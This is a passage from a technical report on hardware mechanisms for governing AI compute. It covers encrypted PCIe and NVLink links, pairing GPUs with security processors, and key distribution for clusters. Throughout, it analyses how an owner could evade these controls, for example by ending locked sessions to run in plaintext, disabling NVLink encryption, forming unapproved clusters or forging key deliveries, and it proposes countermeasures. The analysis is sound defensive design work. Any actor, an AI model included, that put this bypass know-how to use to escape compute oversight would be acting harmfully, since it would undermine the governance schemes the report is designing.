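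The module can change keys later without pausing traffic. Each port can hold two sets of keys, so the module loads the new set while the old one is still in use. It tells both receivers to expect the new keys and then tells both senders to switch. The key bit in the packet's prefix shows the receiver which set to use, and the receiver retires the old set when the first packet under the new keys arrives. A port must be ready for the new keys within 10 milliseconds of the command.

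### What TDISP locks

An encrypted link would not help much if the hypervisor could reconfigure the accelerator during a job. TDISP prevents this by moving a device interface (the whole accelerator or a part assigned to one virtual machine) through four states.

| State | What the interface does |
|---|---|
| Unlocked | Works for ordinary virtual machines, including in plaintext, and promises no protection |
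| Locked | Keeps its configuration fixed while the protected virtual machine checks it |
| Running | Allows access to protected memory only over its assigned stream, with the T bit set |
| Error | Blocks access to protected memory and exposes no confidential data |

Locking fixes the host addresses mapped to the accelerator's memory, the accelerator's PCIe identifier, and the stream that carries protected traffic. The lock request can also freeze the table that directs interrupts and forbid firmware updates. The accelerator then reports its settings, and the virtual machine requests the running state if it accepts them. Any later change that affects security, or a failure of the encrypted stream, moves the interface to the error state.

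Even in the running state, TDISP protects only the memory that the accelerator's maker designated as protected. The rest accepts ordinary packets, and the interface does not have to secure configuration requests. If the maker left the registers that start programs unprotected, a rewired host might be able to use them during an approved session.

The larger gap is that the hypervisor can end the session at any time with a stop command or a full reset. The interface then returns to the unlocked state, and the accelerator erases the customer's data. The standard does not require protection against a hypervisor that denies service. Ending the session this way exposes none of a cloud customer's secrets, although the customer loses the job. But it also lets an owner who is trying to escape a rule use the accelerator in plaintext.

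### Moving the keys to an external processor

The TDX module keeps the keys from the hypervisor, but it sets up encryption when the hypervisor requests it, without checking whether the job is allowed. An owner who controls the server can therefore start as many sessions as the hardware supports. The module cannot replace an external security processor that would issue keys only for permitted jobs.

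An external security processor could act as the TSM without sitting on the data path. The host's software could carry its SPDM messages without being able to read them, just as the hypervisor does for the TDX module. Intel's device guide describes the TSM as a logical part of the host but does not specify its exact form. An accelerator that does not authenticate the TSM would probably not detect that it was on a separate chip.

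The host's port, called the root port, is harder to control. Under the standard, one agent directs both ports, but on Intel hosts the root port's keys are loaded through Intel's own registers, defined in its *Root Complex IDE Key Configuration Unit Software Programming Guide*. Once the operator has enabled TDX Connect, only the TDX module can change the root port's security settings. AMD's version instead relies on ordinary system software to set up the root port's registers, according to *PCI/IDE: Add IDE establishment helpers* (Williams, 2025), a proposed addition to Linux. Williams treats this setup as separate from programming the keys, which goes through a driver for the platform's trusted module.

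The work is also hard to split between an external processor and the TDX module, because TDISP requires the same SPDM session to carry both the key commands and the commands that lock and start the accelerator. The external processor would have to take over both jobs, or the CPU's maker would have to change the module to require the processor's approval first.

Putting the security processor on the data path avoids the problem with the root port. The processor would look like a PCIe device to the host and like a host to the accelerator. The TDX module would set up K₁ with the processor, and the processor would set up K₂ with the accelerator. Each connection resembles an ordinary one, so the host might need few changes. But the customer's virtual machine would receive the processor's certificate and have to rely on the processor to attest to the accelerator behind it. The processor would also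 have to present the accelerator's memory and settings to the host. The ccAI controller already sits on the data path, although it sends plaintext to the accelerator.

| What the external processor needs | Position under the standards and on Intel hosts |
|---|---|
| To check the accelerator's identity and firmware | Permitted |
| To program the accelerator's keys | Permitted, in the SPDM session that also carries TDISP commands |
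| To program the host port's keys | Depends on the CPU's maker; Intel reserves this for the TDX module |
| To approve a job before issuing keys | Left open |
| To prove its own identity to the accelerator | Optional in the standard, but Intel's host does not support it |
| To have the accelerator reject keys from anyone else | Not foreseen |
| To have the accelerator refuse plaintext between sessions | Not foreseen; the unlocked state allows plaintext |

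The last two rows matter most for bypass, and the security processor cannot supply either by itself. If the first SPDM session closes and another party opens a new one to program keys, the accelerator has to erase the old keys before it continues. Erasing them protects the earlier user's data, but the new party still gets a working accelerator.

An accelerator's maker could add the missing checks. Intel's guide allows a second authentication stage after the SPDM session opens, in which the accelerator checks the host by a method its maker chooses. The maker could use this stage to require proof that the other side is an approved security processor. The maker would also have to prevent the accelerator from doing useful work in the unlocked state, although the standard assumes that ordinary virtual machines can use the device in that state.

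Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a form of confidential computing that does not use IDE. Software encrypts data and leaves it in a bounce buffer, an unprotected part of the host's memory. The GPU copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it internally. An external processor might fit this method more easily, because the keys do not have to go into the root port. NVIDIA's driver and firmware would still have to accept keys from the external processor, and the GPU would still have to refuse to run work without them.

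### The flaws published in December 2025

On 9 December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) described three flaws in the IDE standard itself. Four Intel employees found them: Arie Aharon, Raghunandan Makaram, Scott Constable and Shalini Sharma. Makaram is also an inventor on the 2021 patent. All three flaws involve old or misplaced packets that a receiver wrongly accepts:

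- **CVE-2025-9612.** An attacker may be able to reorder or replay encrypted packets without detection, so that the receiver acts on stale data.
- **CVE-2025-9613.** PCIe numbers each read request so that the sender can match the reply to it. If a request times out and the sender reuses its number, a reply to the old request may pass for a reply to the new one.
- **CVE-2025-9614.** When an accelerator moves from one user to another without a complete change of keys or removal of pending traffic, a delayed write from the first user may take effect in the second user's session.

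An attacker needs physical or low-level access to the link to exploit the flaws. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, PCI-SIG said they could let such an attacker break the isolation between protected environments. PCI-SIG still rated their severity low, at 1.8 out of 10 on the current version of the standard severity scale and 3.0 on the previous one.

Other ratings are higher. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) includes a score of 5.1 from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation at the time. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9613* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 6.5. The ratings differ partly because the 1.8 in AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) is based on a complex attack that requires high privileges, whereas CISA's score is based on a simple one that requires none. An owner trying to bypass a security processor already has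 the privileges and physical access, so the low rating is less reassuring for governance than for an ordinary data centre.

PCI-SIG drafted a correction for versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, which makers can also apply to products based on version 5. Adoption was at an early stage when the flaws became public. Of 25 organisations, the CERT Coordination Center listed Intel and AMD as affected, four as not affected, including NVIDIA, and 19 as "unknown", including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Intel issued guidance for its Xeon 6 processors and recommended the first production release of TDX Connect as extra protection against the delayed-write flaw. AMD expected that its EPYC 9005 processors might be affected but listed no fix on the day the flaws became public.

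The flaws mainly threaten data integrity and the separation between users. An attacker can only delay, repeat or misdirect packets that an approved device has already encrypted. None of the flaws reveals a key or lets an attacker create a valid packet with new contents, so an unapproved host still cannot start a session.

They could still weaken inspection. For example, a security processor might check a write that replaces one program with another, then check the command to run the new one. If the owner can delay the write on the last link without detection, the accelerator may run the old program instead. This would help the owner only if the old program was already in the accelerator's memory and the new rules forbade it. Changing keys and clearing pending traffic at every change of job should stop writes from crossing between sessions. To prevent reordering within a session, the accelerator's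 own port needs the corrected checks.

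## Encrypting traffic between GPUs and through switches

PCIe encryption covers the path between an accelerator and its host. GPUs in the same server or rack exchange most of their data over NVLink, which has its own encryption. If an owner can use NVLink freely, they can easily evade a limit on cluster size even when every host link is secure. The owner could get approval for eight small jobs, start them on eight GPUs that share an NVLink network, and combine the results into one large training run. A security processor that issued keys only for the host links would have no record of this.

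Training needs fast links because the GPUs have to keep combining results. Each GPU works on different examples and computes a gradient, which contains a proposed change to every weight in the model. The GPUs then add up their gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. If two GPUs train a model with 7 billion weights and store each proposed change in two bytes, each has to send 14 GB at every step. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured how fast data moves in a server with B300 GPUs, which belong to the Blackwell generation, while confidential computing is on:

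| Route | Measured rate | Time to send 14 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink between two GPUs | 510 GB/s | 0.03 seconds |
| PCIe from one GPU to the host | 12 GB/s | 1.2 seconds |
| Fallback over ordinary networking software, with NVLink disabled | about 0.01 GB/s | 23 minutes |

An owner could probably write software faster than the fallback, but the PCIe route was still about 40 times slower than NVLink. Controlling who can use NVLink would therefore limit joint training substantially. Petrie and Aarne list this among the uses of encrypted links, because a training run cannot grow beyond the GPUs that can decrypt its traffic.

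### NVLink encryption from Hopper to Rubin

| Generation and mode | GPUs in one protected group | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Not supported |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8, with 4 switches | Plaintext |
| Blackwell, HGX servers | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Rubin, NVL72 rack (announced January 2026) | 72, with 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

NVIDIA's first confidential GPUs were the H100 and H200 of the Hopper generation. Protected PCIe mode gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitch chips in an HGX server, NVIDIA's standard eight-GPU design. It encrypts traffic to the host but not over NVLink, relying on no other customer sharing the switches. When NVIDIA announced general availability of this mode, it listed the removal of NVLink encryption as a performance improvement. According to a reply on the NVIDIA Developer Forums, this was an explicit trade-off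 to meet customer demand, and an eavesdropper would probably have to modify the circuit board, with a tap that might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

These obstacles matter less in a governance scheme, where the adversary may be an owner who wants a larger cluster. Unlike a thief, the owner doesn't have to decode NVLink traffic, because the GPUs at both ends already handle NVLink.

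In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode that encrypts NVLink among up to eight GPUs, but release notes from NVIDIA (2025) that month still listed a temporary limit of one GPU per confidential virtual machine. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, an early reply promises the feature in a later driver, and a user then confirms that eight B200 GPUs work with full NVLink encryption under driver 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* now lists NVLink encryption for both B200 and B300 servers.

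Outside tests support this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports running models on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink. Yin and Wang ran two B300s with encrypted NVLink and confirmed that groups of four started correctly, but a host software fault kept them from testing all eight. The published limit of eight GPUs is well short of the 72 in a Blackwell NVL72 rack.

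Rubin's rack-wide encryption is supposed to close that gap, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole rack as a single security domain.

The owner can turn the encryption off, at least on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid obtained their unencrypted baseline by changing a setting on the same eight GPUs and restarting the virtual machine without protection. An owner could do the same to get a fast, unencrypted network of eight GPUs, so the shipping product fails the first of the five conditions.

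### Who generates the NVLink keys

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that, for traffic to the host, the driver in the customer's virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on session keys when the machine starts. They do not explain how the GPUs get their keys for NVLink. The GPUs might agree on keys directly, or the driver might generate them and send them through its encrypted session with each GPU. Having the host's own software generate them would make little sense, because the host's operator could then read the traffic.

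The host groups the GPUs using a program called Fabric Manager, which sets the switches' routing tables. On the server that Yin and Wang tested, it offered 15 possible groups: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. Activating a group took 10 to 20 seconds. Two customers with two GPUs each could use the server at the same time, and each could reach only its own pair.

A customer can check that the GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode, but cannot verify the Fabric Manager software, its configuration or the routing tables. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a protected virtual machine that can attest to its own state, and signing the routing tables.

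This gap is more serious for governance because the hardware's owner also runs Fabric Manager. If a GPU shares NVLink keys with any genuine NVIDIA GPU in its group, the owner could form a cluster that nobody approved, and encryption would protect that cluster from everyone else. To prevent this, the GPUs would have to refuse NVLink keys unless the security processor had approved the group. NVIDIA's published descriptions do not mention such outside approval.

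### Hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption

A message between two GPUs in one of these servers passes through an NVSwitch chip. As with PCIe, the encryption can stop at the switch and start again, or it can run the whole way:

hop-by-hop: GPU A → (key 1) → switch → (key 2) → GPU B

end-to-end: GPU A → (key 3) → switch → (key 3) → GPU B

| | Hop-by-hop | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Where plaintext appears | In both GPUs and the switch | In the two GPUs |
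| Chips that users must trust | Both GPUs and every switch on the way | The two GPUs |
| What a substitute switch without keys can do | Block traffic | Block, delay or misdirect traffic, and record how much each GPU sends to which others |
| What a compromised switch with all its keys can do | Read, change and copy the data, or pass it to an unapproved GPU | The same as a substitute switch, since it has no keys to the data |
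| Whether the switch can do arithmetic on the data | Yes | No |

The entries assume that each GPU authenticates the device at the other end of its encrypted link. If a GPU accepted any switch, an owner could install a substitute that negotiates new keys with every GPU and connects the GPUs in any combination. Hop-by-hop encryption therefore requires switches to have identity keys and pass the same checks as the accelerators. Even a genuine switch would need protected routing tables, because otherwise it could decrypt data from an approved GPU and forward it to an unapproved one.

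Blackwell appears to use end-to-end encryption. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that Hopper's protected group includes the switches, while Blackwell's excludes them, so Blackwell's switches cannot work on plaintext. This makes the unverified routing tables less dangerous to a customer, because if Fabric Manager sends a message to the wrong GPU, that GPU cannot decrypt it.

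As on PCIe, the choice also determines what a security processor can inspect. A processor inside a switch that re-encrypts the data could enforce rules about the content of NVLink traffic.

### The keys in a 72-GPU rack

Each of the 72 Blackwell GPUs in an NVL72 rack has 18 NVLink connections to the switches. The number of keys depends on what each key covers:

| One key for each | Keys in the rack | Keys in each GPU | What the keys from one compromised GPU unlock |
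|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of GPUs | 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 | 71 | Traffic to and from that GPU |
| Sending GPU | 72 | 72 | Everything that any GPU in the rack sends |
| Physical link to a switch | 72 × 18 = 1,296 | 18 | Traffic on that GPU's own links |

These counts assume each pair or link uses one key for both directions. Separate keys for each direction would double the first total to 5,112 and the third to 2,592.

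All 2,556 keys take up about 82 kilobytes at 32 bytes each, which a small security processor could hold, so storage is not the difficulty. With one key per sender, the rack has far fewer keys, but each GPU still has to hold 72, one for sending and 71 for receiving. This saves work when a GPU sends the same data to many others, because it encrypts the data once instead of up to 71 times.

FlexHEG uses one key per sender, so a single compromised GPU would endanger the whole rack. To limit forgery, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key, which the other GPUs don't have, to sign a hash of what it has sent. The recipients could then detect forged messages, though only after using them, and the scheme has to allow for lost messages.

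A shared sending key also complicates protection against replays. A PCIe port can check that each message has the next number in sequence. If a GPU uses one sequence for messages to different recipients, each recipient receives numbers with gaps and cannot determine whether a missing message went to another GPU or was removed by an attacker. Separate counters for each recipient would solve this for messages to a single GPU, as long as the nonce includes the recipient's identity to prevent repeats. Messages to several GPUs at once would need a counter for each group.

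If each physical link has its own key, the switches become the main risk. An NVL72 rack has 18 NVSwitch chips, so each handles 72 of the 1,296 links. If the GPUs spread their traffic evenly, one compromised switch exposes about an eighteenth of it in plaintext.

### Switches that add and copy data

End-to-end encryption conflicts with a feature that speeds up training. To add up their gradients, GPUs perform an operation called an all-reduce, after which every GPU has the total. Without help from the switches, they can pass partial sums around a ring. If each of *n* GPUs starts with a gradient of size *S*, each has to send

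2 × (n − 1) / n × S

For 72 GPUs and a 14 GB gradient, that is about 27.6 GB per GPU. NVIDIA's SHARP technology lets the switches do the addition instead. Each GPU sends its gradient roughly once, about 14 GB, and the switches send the total to all the GPUs. This nearly halves the traffic and frees the GPUs for other calculations. Models split across several GPUs also need an all-reduce after every layer, during inference as well as training.

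A switch cannot add numbers that it cannot decrypt. Take two four-bit messages, 3 and 5, encrypted with the keystreams 0110 and 1011:

0011 ⊕ 0110 = 0101, which is 5

0101 ⊕ 1011 = 1110, which is 14

The switch would add 5 and 14 to get 19, which overflows four bits and leaves 0011. A receiver with both keystreams would recover 0011 ⊕ 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1110, or 14, instead of the correct sum, 8. The authentication tags would not match either.

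Copying is easier in principle, because a switch can duplicate a ciphertext without reading it, and every recipient can decrypt its copy if they all have the sender's key. This wouldn't work if each pair of GPUs had its own key, since each recipient would need a different ciphertext. Blackwell turns off both functions in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's programming interface for multicast (sending one message to many GPUs) was blocked, and Verma and Drean describe how all-reduces fall back to encrypted messages between individual GPUs.

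According to Verma and Drean, this is because Blackwell excludes the switches from the protected group. That is probably only part of the explanation, because NVIDIA's 2025 release notes also list the multicast interface as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, where the switches are trusted and NVLink is unencrypted.

FlexHEG would keep the feature by making each switch a trusted node. The switch would decrypt the gradients, add them, encrypt the total and send it on. In an NVL72 rack this adds 18 chips that need identity keys, audits and protection against tampering. The encryption work is also heavy. VentureBeat gives the NVLink capacity of a Blackwell rack as 130 TB/s, or about 7.2 TB/s for each switch chip. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 75 operations per byte, each switch would need

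7.2 × 10¹² × 75 = 5.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second,

which is more than a quarter of an H100's peak. A small, auditable processor could not do this itself. It could load keys into fast encryption circuits elsewhere in the switch, but auditors would then have to check that those circuits use only the keys they are given. Rubin doubles the rack's NVLink capacity to 260 TB/s.

### What encryption costs

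Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power, assuming the encryption uses the same resources as AI work. Dedicated encryption circuits take up chip area and power but don't use the GPU's arithmetic units. According to a reply in the forum thread on Blackwell, its NVLink ports have such circuits and encrypt at close to full speed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an interlock too slow to authenticate all traffic could check an unpredictable sample, which would require less processing but let some altered messages through.

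Measurements by Verma and Drean suggest that the circuits work well:

| In confidential mode | Blackwell, NVLink encrypted | Hopper, NVLink in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth kept for large transfers | 89% | 94% |
| Extra delay for each small exchange | 10–15 microseconds | 9–13 microseconds |

Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink but has nearly the same delay, so most of the delay must come from something other than NVLink encryption. Verma and Drean suspect that the cause is work NVIDIA's firmware does for each exchange in confidential mode. The delay matters most for small messages. At 510 GB/s, one megabyte takes about 2 microseconds to send, so an extra 10 microseconds makes the transfer take about six times as long. For a 14 GB gradient, the delay is negligible.

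The performance loss for whole training runs is less clear. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10% to 13% on eight B200s and attributed all of it to encrypted communication between GPUs. Verma and Drean found larger losses when they fine-tuned existing models on eight B300s: 21% when they trained all the weights and 30% when they trained only a small set of added ones. On eight Hopper H200s, where NVLink was unencrypted, the corresponding losses were 18% and 32%. The models differed between the two servers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes it hard to believe that NVLink encryption causes most of the loss. The slow path to the host and the longer time to start each operation probably contribute a lot.

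These losses are high by the standards of the flexHEG proposal. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would be a significant burden in typical cases. They put the threshold at 5% under a regulatory requirement and 20% with high-level support. A 10% loss of speed raises the cost of a training run by about 11%. A governance scheme might avoid some of this loss, because it doesn't have to hide data from the host and could leave out other parts of confidential computing.

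The overhead can be much lower when running trained models. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight with well-configured software, compared with 30% to 40% for some standard configurations.

gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, an AI-generated article, gives a much larger slowdown of 61% and attributes it to the loss of multicast. The test reportedly ran Qwen3.5 397B, a large language model, on the serving software SGLang. The article credits a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda but does not quote it or give the load and settings. The figure has not been traced to the original ticket, so it is not a sound basis for estimating how much encryption slows performance.

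NVIDIA's own test of the same model, using a patched version of SGLang, found losses of only 1.0% to 7.5% on B300s. These figures may understate what users lose by turning on encryption, because NVIDIA ran the unencrypted baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs.

Software can also make the loss of multicast worse than necessary. Verma and Drean describe a fast routine in SGLang that required multicast memory during setup. Without multicast, SGLang switched to slower separate operations. NVIDIA's patch gave the routine ordinary shared memory instead, and it ran in confidential mode. A large slowdown in unpatched software is therefore plausible, but it would not measure how much time the switches had been saving.

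### UALink's security specification

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink, backed by AMD and others. Its security specification, UALinkSec, covers the same kind of traffic. Synopsys (2026) sells a circuit design that follows UALinkSec and supports up to 1,024 accelerators. The design encrypts data in hardware and can replace keys during operation and derive new ones as needed.

A group of 1,024 accelerators has 523,776 possible pairs. Instead of supplying a key for each pair, an external security processor could supply a shared secret, and each chip could calculate the keys it needs from that secret and the identities of the two accelerators. However, if every accelerator held the same secret, extracting it from one would expose all the links.

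Authentication is optional in the Synopsys design. A customer worried only about eavesdropping might leave it off to save bandwidth or power. A governance scheme would have to make it mandatory because the scheme relies on the authentication tags.

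## Binding an accelerator to its security processor

Pairing is meant to bind an accelerator to one security processor, or an approved set, so that it refuses everyone else's keys. Encrypting PCIe and NVLink does not by itself restrict whose keys the accelerator accepts. NVIDIA's GPUs already contain much of the cryptography that pairing needs, but they use it to prove their own identity to customers.

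### How a GPU proves its identity

NVIDIA burns an identity key into each Blackwell GPU's one-time fuses and says that no software, firmware or host can read the key. The company documents few of the details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the H100 works from patents, driver code and intercepted messages.

Five certificates connect an H100's attestation reports to NVIDIA. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

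| Certificate | Whose key it vouches for |
|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority, which signs its own certificate |
| Model | The authority for this model of GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual GPUs |
| Device identity | This GPU |
| Attestation | The key with which this GPU signs its reports |

The GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. Software in the customer's virtual machine checks the certificate chain against its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares the measurements in the GPU's report with NVIDIA's published values. If every check passes, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state.

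According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. The user verifies the chain, so this step doesn't check the host. An owner who rewires a genuine GPU to an unapproved host can run the verification there, and the GPU will pass.

Some H100 boards also have an external root of trust, a separate chip that authenticates the GPU's firmware at start-up. It is the closest thing in current products to an external security processor, but it does not control which host may set up a link.

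### Making the GPU check the processor

For pairing, the accelerator also has to verify the security processor. It could store the public key of a root authority in its fuses and run the following exchange before accepting any session key:

1. The processor sends its certificate and a fresh public value for the key exchange.
2. The accelerator checks that the certificate leads back to the root key in its fuses. It replies with its own public value and a random number.
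3. The processor signs a record of the whole exchange with its identity key.
4. The accelerator checks the signature and only then loads the session keys.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying a signature from an earlier session. The signature also has to cover both public values. Otherwise, the owner could forward a genuine processor's signature but substitute a different public value and obtain the session keys.

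SPDM already supports mutual authentication, though Intel's host does not use it. In *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026) built an emulated computer in which every PCIe and USB device also authenticates the computer's start-up firmware. Start-up took 13% more instructions and 8% more processor cycles, a small overhead for something that happens once. But the devices were emulated, and the goal was to keep malicious devices out of a computer. A governance scheme would need a real GPU that stays idle when the check fails.

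The accelerator should also check which firmware the processor is running. The customer's software does this by downloading and comparing long lists of measurements, which would be awkward for an accelerator. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware standards, suggests a simpler method, in which a device derives its identity key partly from its firmware. A certificate for that key then also covers the firmware. If pairing used this method, a processor with altered firmware would have a different key and no valid certificate, so the accelerator would reject it.

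With the shortcut, a processor that returns to an earlier firmware version regains its earlier key, and the old certificate works again. An owner could exploit this by reinstalling a version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the root authority would have to revoke old certificates and deliver the revocations to every accelerator, or the processor would have to block older firmware.

An accelerator that stores only a root key will accept any processor the root authority has certified. If it also stores the public key of one particular processor, an attacker can't use a key stolen from another processor against it, but repairs become harder.

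### Pairing at the factory, at assembly or in the field

| | At the factory | At server assembly | In the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | The makers of the accelerator and the processor | Both makers and every server manufacturer | Both makers, the data centre and an inspector or remote authority |
| Exposure to diverted parts | Lowest, since accelerators leave already paired | Unpaired accelerators travel to the server manufacturer | Unpaired accelerators pass through the whole supply chain |
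| Replacing a failed processor | Return the accelerator to its maker | Return it to the server manufacturer | Replace the processor on site |
| Who can re-pair | The accelerator's maker | The server manufacturer, ideally with outside approval | The authority or its inspector |

How vulnerable an accelerator is to diversion depends on what it can do before it is paired with a security processor. If it works normally, a thief can use it without ever pairing it. If it does no useful work until paired, a thief who steals it before pairing can't use it without an approved processor.

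It is probably best to bind the accelerator to its security processor in two steps. The accelerator's maker would fuse the root authority's public key into every chip at the factory and ship the chips locked. The server manufacturer or an inspector would later choose the individual processor, and the accelerator would accept the choice only if the root authority had signed it. This gives most of the protection of factory pairing and still lets technicians replace parts on site.

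Hardware often breaks down in a large data centre, so replacing it has to be routine. A security processor for each accelerator is another part that can fail. If an accelerator could never be paired with a new security processor, the failure of a much cheaper chip would make the accelerator worthless.

A re-pairing order could name the accelerator and the new processor and include a number higher than that of any previous order. The accelerator would store the number and reject lower ones, so the owner could not use an old order to restore an earlier pairing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. This would prevent an owner from reporting a working processor as broken and keeping it to experiment on.

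Factory pairing has its own weakness, because a corrupt insider could pair accelerators with processors whose private keys the insider has copied. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and assigning devices to customers at random. If a batch contains *n* bad devices and inspectors test each device with probability *p*, the chance that they test at least one bad device is

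1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in 1,000 devices is sampled, the chance of sampling at least one bad device is 63% when there are 1,000 bad devices but only about 10% when there are 100. Sampling would therefore be reasonably good at catching an attempt to equip a large secret cluster but poor at catching a thief who needs a few accelerators. Random assignment helps in both cases because the insider cannot predict who will receive the bad devices.

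The Open Compute Project's draft also lets an owner who receives a device burn new random data into its fuses and derive a new identity key from that data. Someone who extracted the original secret while the device was in transit would not know the new key. In a governance scheme, the owner is the likely adversary, so an inspector or another trusted party would have to do this instead.

Petrie and Aarne describe a different way to bind an accelerator to its enclosure. The accelerator's firmware, or calibration data it needs to run, could be encrypted with a key that the enclosure derives from its own electrical properties. Breaking the enclosure would destroy the key. But an attacker needs only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to unlock every accelerator they own, and one employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Pairing with fresh session keys avoids this problem because there is no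 common secret to leak.

### Sending, deriving or sharing the session key

Once the accelerator has authenticated the processor, the two need a session key. The simplest method is for the processor to generate one and send it encrypted. This suits groups, because the processor can send the same key to many devices. But the owner could record the message and replay it later to make the accelerator load an old key. If the accelerator also restarted its message counter, it would repeat nonces under the old key, which breaks AES-GCM's security. The processor could prevent the replay by including a fresh random number from the accelerator in the message.

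If keys are sent encrypted with the accelerator's long-lived public key, anyone who later extracts the matching private key can decrypt every recorded key delivery, and then the recorded traffic. PCIe avoids this by sending link keys through an SPDM session that has its own temporary secrets.

In the other common method, both sides derive the key from a shared secret, as in the exchange of aG and bG. Both contribute fresh random values, so a replayed message does not produce an old key. If they erase *a* and *b* afterwards, extracting their identity keys will not reveal past sessions. The H100 and its driver already use this method. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the two derive from one master secret, including 32 for the engines that copy data between the host and the GPU. The method is less convenient for groups, because each exchange involves only two devices.

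A third method requires several parties to contribute to the key. Take a toy secret, 7, and hide it in the line

y = 7 + 3x (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means keeping the remainder after division by 11. Three parties receive the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, which have the values 10, 2 and 5. Any two parties can reconstruct the line and read off its value at x = 0, which is 7. A single point is compatible with every possible secret, so one party alone learns nothing. Real systems use much larger numbers, and a steeper requirement, such as three parties out of five, uses a curve instead of a line.

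If each key is split into shares held by different parties, even a compromised processor cannot start a session unless enough parties agree. This would require little communication. If 100,000 accelerators each needed a new key every day, with shares from three parties, the parties would send about 3.5 shares a second in total. Availability is the bigger concern, since an outage or a political dispute could stop work in every data centre. The accelerator should combine the shares internally, because any other device that combines them holds the complete key.

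In FlexHEG, several parties sign an update to the rules and the guarantee processor counts their signatures, but the key is not split between the parties. An approval can then cover many sessions without further contact, but a compromised processor could ignore the count. For ordinary sessions, it is probably best for the processor and accelerator to derive a shared key and use it to secure a channel, over which the processor distributes group keys. Several parties could still control which processors are valid.

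### Forming an encrypted cluster

FlexHEG's protocol for forming a cluster sends keys between guarantee processors. Suppose that three accelerators, A, B and C, each have their own processor. A sends data to B and C, B sends data to C, and C sends data to A. The protocol has seven steps:

1. The operator declares these four routes, with an ID for each device.
2. Each processor works out its recipients. A's processor finds B and C, B's finds C, and C's finds A.
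3. Each processor obtains its recipients' public keys. In the approval version, it asks an outside governance system for permission, and the system returns the keys with an approval certificate. In the decentralised version, it looks the keys up in a local table.
4. Each processor generates a random session key (K_A, K_B or K_C) and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. A's processor encrypts one copy of K_A for B and another for C. B's processor encrypts K_B for C, and C's encrypts K_C for A. They then send the copies.
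6. The recipients decrypt the keys and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the keys into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

| Node | Encrypts with | Decrypts with |
|---|---|---|
| A | K_A | K_C |
| B | K_B | K_A |
| C | K_C | K_A and K_B |

If the operator now wants to add a fourth accelerator, D, the governance system in the approval version can refuse. It can also limit the bandwidth or duration of each connection. In the decentralised version, D can join if its public key is in the table. The table shows that D is genuine but not that anyone has permitted this cluster, so the processors would need their own rules to limit cluster size.

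Approval is therefore better for limiting clusters, though it gives the governance system a record of every cluster and can delay work if the system fails. Approval could also require less public-key cryptography. If 100,000 accelerators all had to communicate directly with one another, each processor would have to encrypt its session key 99,999 times, which would take about 100 seconds at 1,000 encryptions a second.

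The decentralised version also depends on who writes the table. Petrie and Aarne expect the accelerator's manufacturer to provide it in most cases. For an international agreement, they suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them. Outsiders could then spot a secret device unless all the monitors had missed it or agreed to include it.

As listed, the seven steps do not verify that K_A came from A's processor, which leaves an opening for bypass. Anyone can encrypt a message with B's public key, so an owner could invent a key, encrypt it for B and claim to be A. Checking A's approval would not catch this, because A is approved. The sender should sign each key delivery, along with the recipient's ID and a fresh random number, and the recipient should check the signature before loading the key.

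The protocol also binds guarantee processors only to each other, not to the accelerator, which still receives plaintext. To make an accelerator useless outside the enclosure, the guarantee processor would need a separate, authenticated link to the accelerator, with keys that the accelerator accepts only after the pairing check.

### Forged messages and periodic signatures

Using one key per sender saves work when A sends the same data to B and C, but B must then hold K_A. The same key creates and checks authentication tags, so an attacker who compromises B can forge a message from A to C that passes C's check.

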